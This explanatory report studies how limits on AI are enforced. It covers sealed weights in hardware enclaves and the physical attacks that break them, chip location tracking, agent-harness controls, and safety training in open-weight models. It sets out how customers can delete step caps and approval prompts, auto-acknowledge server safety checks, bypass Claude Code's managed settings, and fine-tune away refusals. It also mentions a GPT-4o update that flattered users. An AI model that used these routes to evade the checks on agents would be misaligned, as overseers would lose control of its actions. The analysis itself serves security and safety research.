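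Twelve years may overstate how strong the protection was. Microsoft gave owners an official developer mode in which they could install emulators and their own programs, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the console. Many of its games were also available on PCs, where they were easier to pirate. The low success rate is better evidence of strength, because it doesn't depend on how many people tried.

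### Sealed weights on a customer's premises

A hospital might want to use an AI model to read patient records that the hospital can't send to another company. The model's provider could install it on the hospital's servers, but then somebody there could copy the weights. Confidential computing, which uses enclaves large enough for a whole virtual machine and its AI chips, is meant to protect both the hospital and the provider.

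The provider delivers the weights encrypted. The hospital's server starts the provider's program in an enclave and sends an attestation to the provider, which checks it and releases the decryption key. The program then decrypts the weights inside the enclave and answers the hospital's questions without sending the records anywhere. In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that they would offer Google's Gemini models in customers' own data centres on Nvidia chips with confidential computing.

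The sealed program could also contain agency limits, such as a step cap or a log of what the model did. If the hospital edited that code, the hash would change and the provider would not release the key. This would let the provider enforce a limit on a machine the hospital owns, though the hospital would still control what goes into the enclave. It could, for example, get around a per-task step cap by splitting a long task into several short ones, unless the program kept a running total that the hospital couldn't reset.

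Stolen weights are more like a film than an Xbox game, because they run on anybody's hardware. If one customer extracts them, everyone who receives a copy can use the model without its enclave, and the provider can't recall the copies. A leading model could also be valuable enough to justify an attack costing millions, so a protection that costs each owner more than $600 to break would be far too weak.

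### Three attacks on server enclaves

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the enclaves in server processors. All three place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. The board can read or change the signals that pass through it. All three attacks require physical access to the server, and one of them, TEE.fail, also requires control of its operating system, but an attacker who owns the server already has both.

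| Attack | What the device does | Cost of equipment | What it breaks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Redirects access to protected memory | Under €50 | Intel and AMD enclaves | Intel: out of scope, but a mode on newer chips gives some extra protection |
| WireTap | Reads encrypted data on older memory (DDR4) | Under $1,000 | Intel's SGX enclaves and their attestation | Intel: out of scope |
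| TEE.fail | Reads encrypted data on newer memory (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD enclaves, and deployments that rely on Nvidia's attestation | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no mitigations planned |

Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel and AMD had used software to fix an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven attributes Battering RAM to the hardware's architecture, which makes it hard to fix. The other two attacks came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap device can be made from readily available second-hand electronics.

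In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) observed memory in this way with a setup that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate they cite of about $170,000. They say that hobbyists could build it.

Part of the weakness comes from Intel's decision to protect more memory. Earlier enclaves in its PC processors covered up to 512 megabytes, while the server versions cover up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel gave up the protection against altered or replayed data and adopted deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory location always encrypts to the same result. An observer who can't decrypt anything can still recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change this on existing processors with an update.

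The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys. The researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and used it to sign reports that falsely vouched for unprotected machines. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. They could then run AI workloads without protection while the remote party saw evidence of a sealed enclave.

A provider that relied on such a report would release its decryption key to an unprotected machine. An attacker needs to break only one enclave and can then use its key to make false reports elsewhere. The manufacturer could revoke the key only if it knew which one had leaked, the same difficulty that the AACS consortium had with SlySoft.

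### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that Intel's similar position has not changed. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE for the two earlier attacks.

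This is reasonable for the setting the makers had in mind, in which a company rents a server in a large cloud data centre and worries about other customers or intruders who have taken over the operating system. Few of these opponents can open the machine, because the cloud company guards the building. KU Leuven gives data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of those who still could.

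The hardware makers assumed that whoever owns the building would guard the machine. With sealed weights, that owner is the customer, who is also the opponent, and the attacks the makers exclude are the ones the customer can most easily carry out. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone join with their own server. One of the systems they broke handles transactions worth millions of dollars each month.

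Microsoft's designers, by contrast, expected the Xbox One's owner to tamper with its memory and treated everything in it as suspect. A server enclave may have stronger cryptography than a 2013 console, but a buyer can't infer from that how well the enclave will resist tampering by its owner.

Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected. Since TEE.fail, some users of enclaves have begun to check whether a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors whose location they know. This makes attacks harder, but users must then trust the data centre's operator, which many of them had adopted enclaves to avoid. A provider of sealed weights might install locked cages and cameras at the customer's site, or require the customer to use a third party's building.

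The provider can also choose its customers. A hospital under contract can be sued and has little to gain from stealing a model. Sealed weights may be safe enough with such a customer, even though the hardware would not stop a determined owner. They would be much less safe with an anonymous buyer, or in a country whose government wanted the weights.

### Chips that report where they are

Governments want AI chips to enforce a different rule. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have diverted many of them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 diverted chips in 2024 and 2025. The figure is uncertain because it has to include undetected smuggling.

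Location verification would help find such chips. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because light would need about 25 milliseconds to get there and back.

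The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but she can't make the signal travel faster. This makes delay a much better input than the number from a network card. She could still cheat by extracting the key the chip uses to sign its replies and installing it in a small computer in Singapore. So the method needs a tamper-resistant key, as attestation does.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. Tavenner, who interviewed one of them, reports that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all their criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also favours delay-based methods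 and considers a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap.

The owner of a smuggled chip can ignore the pings and go on using it, but the authorities can use the missing replies to identify which shipment to investigate. The CSET researchers expect the method to work by producing such leads and raising smugglers' costs, though they say nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. The method is more like a shop's browser check than secure boot, since the browser check can help the server notice an attack but doesn't prevent it.

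On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in government audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves. The delays are probably better evidence, since the customer controls the servers.

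### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering and any failure to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

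Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, giving an owner time to move smuggled chips before the inspectors came. The quoted wording does allow announced audits, though the department could still require surprise visits.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for software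 tracking.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled his support for adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 3 December 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to attach them. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for more than half a century.

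### Chips that limit their own use

Some researchers want chips to refuse certain work as well as report their location. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would put a secure processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would check what the chip was doing and could block it. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would disable itself. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could update the rules, for instance to require a licence for training runs above a certain size.

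FlexHEG is still a research proposal, and the Chip Security Act would not require it. The committee's version orders a study of "enhanced" mechanisms, due two years after enactment, and the Commerce Department could take up to two more years to require any of them. Rehman points out that stronger mechanisms therefore might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. Chips already sold would not have them.

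A limit enforced by each AI chip would have one advantage over sealed weights. An attacker who breaks one enclave can copy the weights it held, but breaking one chip removes the limit from only that chip, unless the attack also yields a key or a method that works cheaply on the others. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so the cost of physically attacking each one adds up. If an attack cost $5,000 a chip, removing the limit from 20,000 chips would cost $100 million.

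The cost of an attack also has to be high relative to the chip's value. The Xbox designers' $600 would add only 2% to the price of a $30,000 AI chip, and a government that wanted the computing power would pay that. Such a government could also afford the laboratory equipment that Microsoft assumed its customers would never buy.

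## Agent limits that run in the customer's own program

Console makers build their rules into the hardware because they don't trust the console's owner. Few limits on AI agents are protected this way. Many are a few lines of code in the harness, the program around the model, and the customer who runs the harness can change them with a text editor.

### One task in OpenAI's sample program

In computer use, a model operates a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots and requesting clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI publishes a guide for developers who want to build this into their own products. One exercise uses a fictional web page about a parcel. The model has to find out where the parcel is, and a program on the customer's computer runs the browser:

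1. The program sends OpenAI's server the task and offers the model the computer tool.
2. The model's reply requests a screenshot. The program takes one and sends it.
3. The next reply requests a left click at a particular point on the screen.
4. The program finds the "Show pickup details" control on the page and checks that the point lies inside it. It repeats the check just before clicking, in case the page has changed.
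5. The program clicks, takes another screenshot and sends that.
6. The model reads the locker number and pickup code from the screenshot and replies with the answer. Before reporting success, the program checks for itself that the details are open.

The request in step 3 specifies a mouse button and two coordinates. Its "completed" status means only that the model has finished writing the request, whether or not the click has happened. According to OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the guide, the customer's harness "acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse". If the harness ignores the request or clicks somewhere else, the server can detect this only from the next screenshot, which the harness also supplies.

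OpenAI tells developers who is responsible for all this: "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup."

### Who could delete each control

A second sample in the guide gives the model more freedom by letting it write short scripts that operate a whole desktop. The customer's program passes each script to an isolated machine, which runs it. OpenAI recommends this method for its GPT-6 Astra model.

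The sample has a step cap of 20 replies. The customer's program counts them, and if the 20th reply still requests an action, the program stops with an error instead of carrying it out, so it acts on at most 19 replies. The customer can raise the cap or restart the program whenever it stops.

The other controls in the two samples are also in the customer's code:

| Control | What the sample does | How the customer could remove it |
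|---|---|---|
| Step cap | Stops if the 20th reply still requests an action | Change the number |
| Tool list | Stops if the model names any tool except the one on offer | Delete the comparison |
| Allowed actions | Permits only screenshots and left clicks on one control | Make the check accept everything |
| Network block | Cancels every request that the web page makes | Delete one line |
| Approval | Shows each script and waits for someone to type "yes" | Delete the question, or have the program answer it |

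Each of these changes would take a programmer a few minutes. OpenAI's customers have the source code, which OpenAI expects them to adapt, whereas the owner of the drawing program had to find its licence check in software that the vendor might have obfuscated. In the cost model for shared breaks, C is close to zero even for a single user.

However, the person who uses the agent may not be able to make these changes. Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on OpenAI's API and runs the harness on its own servers. The company can delete the step cap, but a traveller who uses the agent through the company's website can't. The harness is a client to OpenAI and a server to the traveller. If the company shipped the harness as an app that ran on the traveller's laptop, she could edit it too.

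This isn't a design flaw in the samples, because the customer sets these limits to protect herself from a runaway agent that could delete her files or run up a bill. She has no reason to defeat them, so the rule against trusting the client applies only when somebody else relies on the limits. If a regulator required a person to review an agent's work every 20 steps, for example, the loop in the sample would be poor evidence that a company was complying.

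A step cap can also allow more actions than the number it sets, because it counts replies, and a single reply may contain a script that sends 500 emails. In its setup instructions, OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions in the functions a script can call and in the machine that runs it. It also warns that the sample's 30-second timeout limits only how long the customer's program waits. The script may keep running after that unless its machine has its own limit.

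Some customers rent the agent's browser or desktop from another company, and OpenAI advises them to use that company's network rules to restrict which sites the agent can reach. These rules are outside the harness, so editing the harness doesn't remove them. But they still don't bind a customer who can change them through her account with the rental company.

### AutoGPT and the missing loop

Customers can also supply the agent loop itself. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, each API request returned a single reply, so the model would not work on its own for an hour, searching the web and saving files. Someone looking only at the product might have mistaken this for a limit on the model's autonomy.

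At the end of that month, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that connected to the same API. The user gave it a goal, and AutoGPT instructed the model to reply in a fixed format that named one command, such as a web search. AutoGPT then ran the command, added the result to the next prompt and repeated the process. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, kept a to-do list and used the model to carry out the first task, add new ones and put the list in order.

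The API accepted any text, including an account of the previous step, and returned text that a program could act on, so neither program had to break anything to run the model in a loop. OpenAI had chosen to sell the model for single answers but had not blocked loops. In June 2023 OpenAI made such programs easier to write by letting the model request functions in a structured format.

Even if OpenAI had meant to prevent loops, leaving them out of its own products would not have worked for long, because once one person had written AutoGPT, anyone with access to the API could download and run it. The early programs often repeated the same steps or lost track of the goal, so the models' weakness at planning over many steps limited agents more than the missing loop did. Models have since become much better at this kind of planning.

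AutoGPT had its own agency limit, which required the user to approve each command by typing "y". But the user could approve a batch of commands in advance, or use a start-up option to run the program in a "continuous" mode, which executed commands without approval. The developers advised against using that mode.

### Safety checks that need an acknowledgement

A provider can try to gain more control over an agent on someone else's machine by having its own server require a confirmation. OpenAI's safety checks for computer use do this, though they are partly server-side and partly client-side.

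OpenAI first sold computer use through Operator, which it launched in January 2025 and ran in a browser on its own machines. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company trained the model to ask the user before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that called for it. On some sites, such as email services, a "watch mode" paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page. Users could not edit the program that did the pausing because they had no copy of it.

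Two months later, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) announced that developers could use the same model through the API. The developer's program now controlled the browser, and OpenAI could no longer pause it. The company listed safety checks and confirmation prompts among the protections it had added for developers and recommended human oversight.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* explains how the checks worked in this earlier interface. There were three:

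- One examined each screenshot for malicious instructions. An attacker can plant text in a web page telling the model to do something the user doesn't want, which is called prompt injection.
- One compared the address of the current site with the conversation, to see whether the site was relevant to the task.
- One looked for addresses of sensitive sites.

If a check found a problem, the model's next request came with a warning. The server refused to continue unless the customer's program sent the warning back, marked as acknowledged, with its next screenshot. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who kept getting this refusal quotes the error message and asks how to stop it or have the agent ignore it and carry on.

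The server enforced the refusal. The customer could not get past it by deleting a check from her own program, because the next reply had to come from the server. But the server could not verify that a person had read the warning. Microsoft told developers to let the end user decide, and its sample program stops and displays "Do you want to proceed? (y/n)". A program that copied the warning into the acknowledgement without asking anyone would have sent the same message.

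Steel, a company that rents out browsers for agents to control, offers developers several starter programs. According to Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, these programs acknowledge every check automatically by default. Steel says this suits a demonstration and advises developers to turn it off in production and ask a human. If a developer forgets, the program will keep acknowledging warnings without asking anyone. In OpenAI's software library, *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem* describes the checks as "acknowledged by the developer", not by the user.

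Microsoft's sample also sends the acknowledgement late, after the program has carried out the requested action and taken a screenshot of the result. Steel says the action has no effect until the program acknowledges the check, but its own code also performs the action first. The server could refuse to continue, but that would prevent only the agent's next step, not the one it had flagged. If the flagged step was a click that sent money, only the customer's program could have stopped it.

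Two of the three checks were also weak because they relied on a web address from the customer's program, which Microsoft says the server evaluated "if provided". If the program left the address out, those two checks had nothing to examine, and if it sent the address of a harmless site instead, they could give the wrong result. Sending a false address is the same false-input attack that worked on the drawing program, except that here the check ran on a server. The customer's program also supplied the screenshots, but a false screenshot would also have left the model without an accurate view of what it was doing.

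Google's interface also relies on the customer's program. Google's *Computer use* describes a safety system that can allow an action, block it or require confirmation, in which case the customer's program is supposed to ask the user and report that she agreed. But the sample confirmation function prints an explanation and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is clearly a placeholder, and Google tells developers to ask the user, but anyone who copies it unchanged gets automatic approval. Customers can also switch off some of the safety policies, such as the one on changing or deleting data, and the scan for prompt injection is off unless they switch it on.

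OpenAI has since replaced the preview tool but kept the checks. In the current guide, a pending safety check stops the parcel program. The developer can add an approval function to let it continue, and OpenAI advises doing so only if the application can handle the checks. This is a better default than Steel's, because the agent stops unless the developer adds that function. But the approval function is part of the customer's program, and it can return "yes" without a person reviewing the check.

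The sample in which the model writes scripts has no step for acknowledging the server's checks. It relies on the customer's own question, "Run this code in the isolated runtime?" OpenAI reminds developers that "The model's request to act is not user permission" and tells them which actions need confirmation, but developers have to implement these rules. The user should personally complete the last step of a password change and approve each payment when the agent is about to make it. For uploading a file, permission in the original instructions can be enough.

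A provider could get better evidence of approval by contacting the user directly, as a bank does when it asks an account owner to approve a payment on her phone. The user's answer would then not pass through the agent's harness. But an AI provider often doesn't know who the end user is. In the travel company's case, OpenAI has an account for the company but not for the traveller.

Requiring an acknowledgement does some good even if a program can fake it, because the developer has to decide what should happen when a warning arrives, and the provider gets a record that the warning was sent. That record might matter in a dispute after an accident, but it doesn't show that anyone was paying attention.

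### Claude Code's organisation-wide settings

A company that gives its programmers an AI agent may want to restrict what they let it do. The employer sets the rule and the programmer is the opponent, even if most programmers do not want to break it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs on the programmer's own computer, where it can edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* explains how a company can set rules for all its staff in an online console. Each copy of Claude Code fetches the rules when it starts and checks for changes every hour. One example set of rules prevents the agent from reading files that often contain passwords and from running a common download command. It also disables the mode in which the agent works without asking for permission. The programmer can't override these rules in her own settings or with a command-line option.

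The server only stores and delivers the rules in "server-managed" settings. The copy of Claude Code on the programmer's machine enforces them when it determines whether to run a command. Similarly, the drawing program checked with a server whether its licence was valid, then enforced the answer itself. Anthropic calls the settings "a client-side control, not a security boundary", and adds that on a machine the company doesn't manage, the user can bypass them without administrator rights.

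Anthropic lists the ways this can happen, and several involve giving Claude Code the wrong rules. Claude Code keeps a copy of the last rules it fetched, and a programmer can edit that copy. The edited version applies when Claude Code starts, and the next successful fetch restores most of the original. Someone who intercepts the network traffic can also alter the rules on their way from the server.

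In other cases, Claude Code has no rules to apply:

- If the programmer deletes the stored copy, the program behaves as if it were starting for the first time. It may open before the rules arrive, which leaves a short period without them.
- If she signs in with an account outside the company's organisation, the server doesn't send her the company's rules.
- If she tells Claude Code to reach the model through another provider, such as Amazon's or Google's cloud service, it doesn't fetch them at all. She can do this by setting a single variable in her terminal.

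She can also replace the program. Versions of Claude Code that predate the feature ignore the rules, and Anthropic says that someone who can run a modified version "can bypass any client-side control".

A failed connection can have the same effect as tampering. By default, Claude Code starts without the server's rules if it fails to fetch them and has no stored copy. A company can make the program exit instead, which protects against an unreliable network. But a session that uses another provider still starts normally, because it never attempts the fetch.

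The rules also don't reach every Anthropic product that runs Claude Code. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, uses Claude Code, but its sessions never fetch rules from the online console. A company that relied only on the console would have a gap in its coverage even if all its staff were honest, so it would not have what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

Like other defaults, such settings are still worth having for the many programmers who have no reason to remove them.

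### Why device management makes the settings stronger

Anthropic recommends a different method for companies that control their employees' computers. Many employers use mobile device management (MDM), software that lets an IT department configure many computers remotely. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* describes how the department can store the rules on each machine, in a system folder or in a part of the operating system reserved for company policy.

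The operating system can then prevent an ordinary user from editing the rules. Claude Code still enforces them on the programmer's computer, but she no longer has full control of the client. The old desktop program that rejected large expense claims worked for the same reason.

Storing the rules on the machine also closes some of the gaps. Claude Code can read them without contacting Anthropic's server, so they apply even when the network is down or the programmer has chosen another provider. By default they also apply to Cowork sessions on the same machine.

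This protection works only if the programmer is not an administrator of her own computer. Programmers often are, because they need to install tools. Anthropic acknowledges that an administrator can edit the rules at their source, and notes that MDM software can restore the original version on a schedule. The edited rules apply until the next restore. Her employer can shorten the interval, but an administrator may also be able to interfere with the MDM software.

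If a company uses both methods, Claude Code by default applies the server's rules and ignores nearly all of those on the machine. Adding one rule in the online console could therefore switch off a much longer list that the company's IT department had installed. A newer setting makes Claude Code combine the two lists.

Even if an employer protects the settings, a programmer may be able to download a copy of Claude Code modified to ignore them into her own folder, unless the employer also controls which software can run. The settings also "bind Claude Code only", so she can avoid them without modifying anything by calling Anthropic's API from another tool.

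The company can move some enforcement to equipment it runs. Anthropic offers tenant restrictions, which work at the network level and limit which organisations' accounts employees can use. They could stop a programmer from signing in with a personal account at the office, but not on a home connection that bypasses the company's network.

The safest choice depends on what the rule is for. A rule that prevents Claude Code from reading a password file works well against the agent's mistakes, but it does little against a programmer who wants the agent to have the password, because she can open the file and paste its contents into the conversation. To prevent that, the company would have to keep the password on a server where neither she nor a program running under her account could read it.

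## Limits trained into models that anyone can download

The limits a developer trains into a model remain even if a customer deletes every control in her harness. The model may still decline a task, or stop and ask before it sends a payment. These limits are part of the weights, so whether she can remove them depends on who holds the weights.

### The same habit on two machines

While a provider keeps a model's weights private, a customer may find a wording that gets around a refusal, but she can't edit the model, and the provider can retrain it after learning of the trick. The trained limit is therefore on the server side. Once a developer publishes the weights, the refusals still work until somebody changes the weights, but they are now on the client side, like the licence check in the drawing program.

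Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the measures a server's operator can take against misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, screening requests and banning users among the measures that require control over access.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

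Some providers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. The limits trained into a hosted model therefore depend on how well the provider controls this retraining. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, could undermine a model's safety training. Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells such a service, argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that fine-tuning access is riskier than ordinary access but less risky than publishing the weights, because the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

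### Filters that come with the model

Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside the weights. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, came with a checker that examined each finished picture and blanked out those it classified as sexual. The checker was separate from the model, so a user could switch it off without changing the model. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable.

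These limits still have some use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) says that they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give other developers a starting point for their own protections. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models.

The owner of a downloaded model can train it to stop refusing without finding the refusal in its weights. She supplies examples of the behaviour she wants, and the training software works out which weights to change. Without such training, a refusal might be better protected than an obfuscated licence check. It has no switch to turn off, because it comes from weights that the model also uses for its ordinary work, and nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads code.

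She may not have to do that herself, because other people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without that skill then download. In the cost model for shared breaks, u is close to zero. The largest models are a partial exception, because they need expensive hardware to run, altered or not.

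### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to remove a safeguard from a model that the opponent holds. Developers can increase it only before release. One approach is to modify a model that has already been trained. Developers can simulate attacks during further training and adjust the weights so that the attacks achieve less, scramble the internal activity that harmful requests trigger, or try to erase dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. The other approach is to leave dangerous material out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge.

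The attacker in these tests has a full copy of the model and may retrain it, edit its weights or interfere with its internal activity as it runs. The attacker also wants the model to stay capable, so *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this condition, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to any request but be of little use in carrying it out.

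Researchers usually measure a defence's resistance in training steps. In each step, the software shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have overcome the best defences in several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar figure for unlearning.

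The number of training steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker who has run a hundred already has the hardware, software and skill to run more.

The cost of data may be a better measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a research collection on biological threats and related subjects, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce. That collection is fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. But an expensive dataset raises only C, the one-off cost. Once somebody has paid it, everyone else can download the retrained model.

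### TamperBench

Before TamperBench, each group of researchers tended to test its own defence with its own attacks, so nobody could compare the results. Hossain and colleagues put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of alteration, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and alteration. Seven were malicious, and the other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to see whether a customer could damage the safeguards by accident.

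An automatic grader then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one alteration raised the score above 0.74 and left general ability largely intact. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less.

The 21 models included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The best version lowered the worst-case score by only 0.12. Hardening had already cut its accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, partly because it no longer followed the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and most made little difference.

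Two of the defences did better against a weaker opponent, who could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After some tuning, one of them reduced the score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every version of these two defences ended at 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might protect a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails without noticing that a few are abusive, but it wouldn't stop anyone who set out to remove the safeguard.

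Most of the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters. In a shorter trial, 64 harmful examples were enough to bring a 70-billion-parameter model to a score of 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model. The grader judged whether answers were convincing, not whether they would work, so the scores show that refusals are easy to remove but don't measure how much harm would follow.

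### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous information, whereas the models tested in TamperBench had already learned it and were then trained to withhold it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, filtered out training text about biology relevant to weapons. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

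O'Brien and colleagues tested the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the published set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

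They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences applied after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid those defences but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

This is still a modest barrier in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The attack took 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour, that costs $136.

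A filtered model can also use knowledge it is given. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. One of the other defences prevented this, but none withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This matters for agents because they can search the web for such passages, though a person who can find the right passage may gain little from having a model read it.

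Filtering may also be hard to get right. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that success depends on details that developers rarely publish.

### Does the resistance come from the missing knowledge?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the result in October 2026 in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, arguing that the filtered models may have relearned slowly because of how their weights happened to be scaled, not because of the information they lacked.

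A toy example shows how scale can matter. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two stored numbers, a and b. It gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 8 and b = 1/8, because the product is 1 either way. But training changes each number in proportion to the other, so a small step changes the product in proportion to

a² + b²

This is 2 for the first version and about 64 for the second, so the second learns about 32 times as fast at first. Language models contain many pairs of numbers that work like this. Anyone can rescale them in one pass, with no data or training, without changing the model's answers.

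Rosati and colleagues did this to two of the models from "Deep Ignorance", one filtered and one not. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on 1,172 of the biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the second column, which gives a median.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
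|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model was slower as released, which is what O'Brien and colleagues would predict. Rescaling removed that difference on the training questions and more than half of it on the new ones. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the dangerous material, but rescaling it the other way made it slower than the filtered one.

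The paper also proves that a model's lack of information about a task can't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn the task slowly. In one example, a model multiplies its input, either 1 or −1, by a single stored number, a. The right answer is the input itself. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the task. But one training step of the right size sets a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

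The proof is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence against filtering than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction calls the earlier results "simply artifacts of the parameterization", while elsewhere the paper limits its conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. The attack was about a thirtieth as long as the one in "Deep Ignorance", and it used exam questions instead of scientific text. It also drew on the full question set, in which choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model could therefore have reached its 45.3% more through exam technique than through knowledge of biology.

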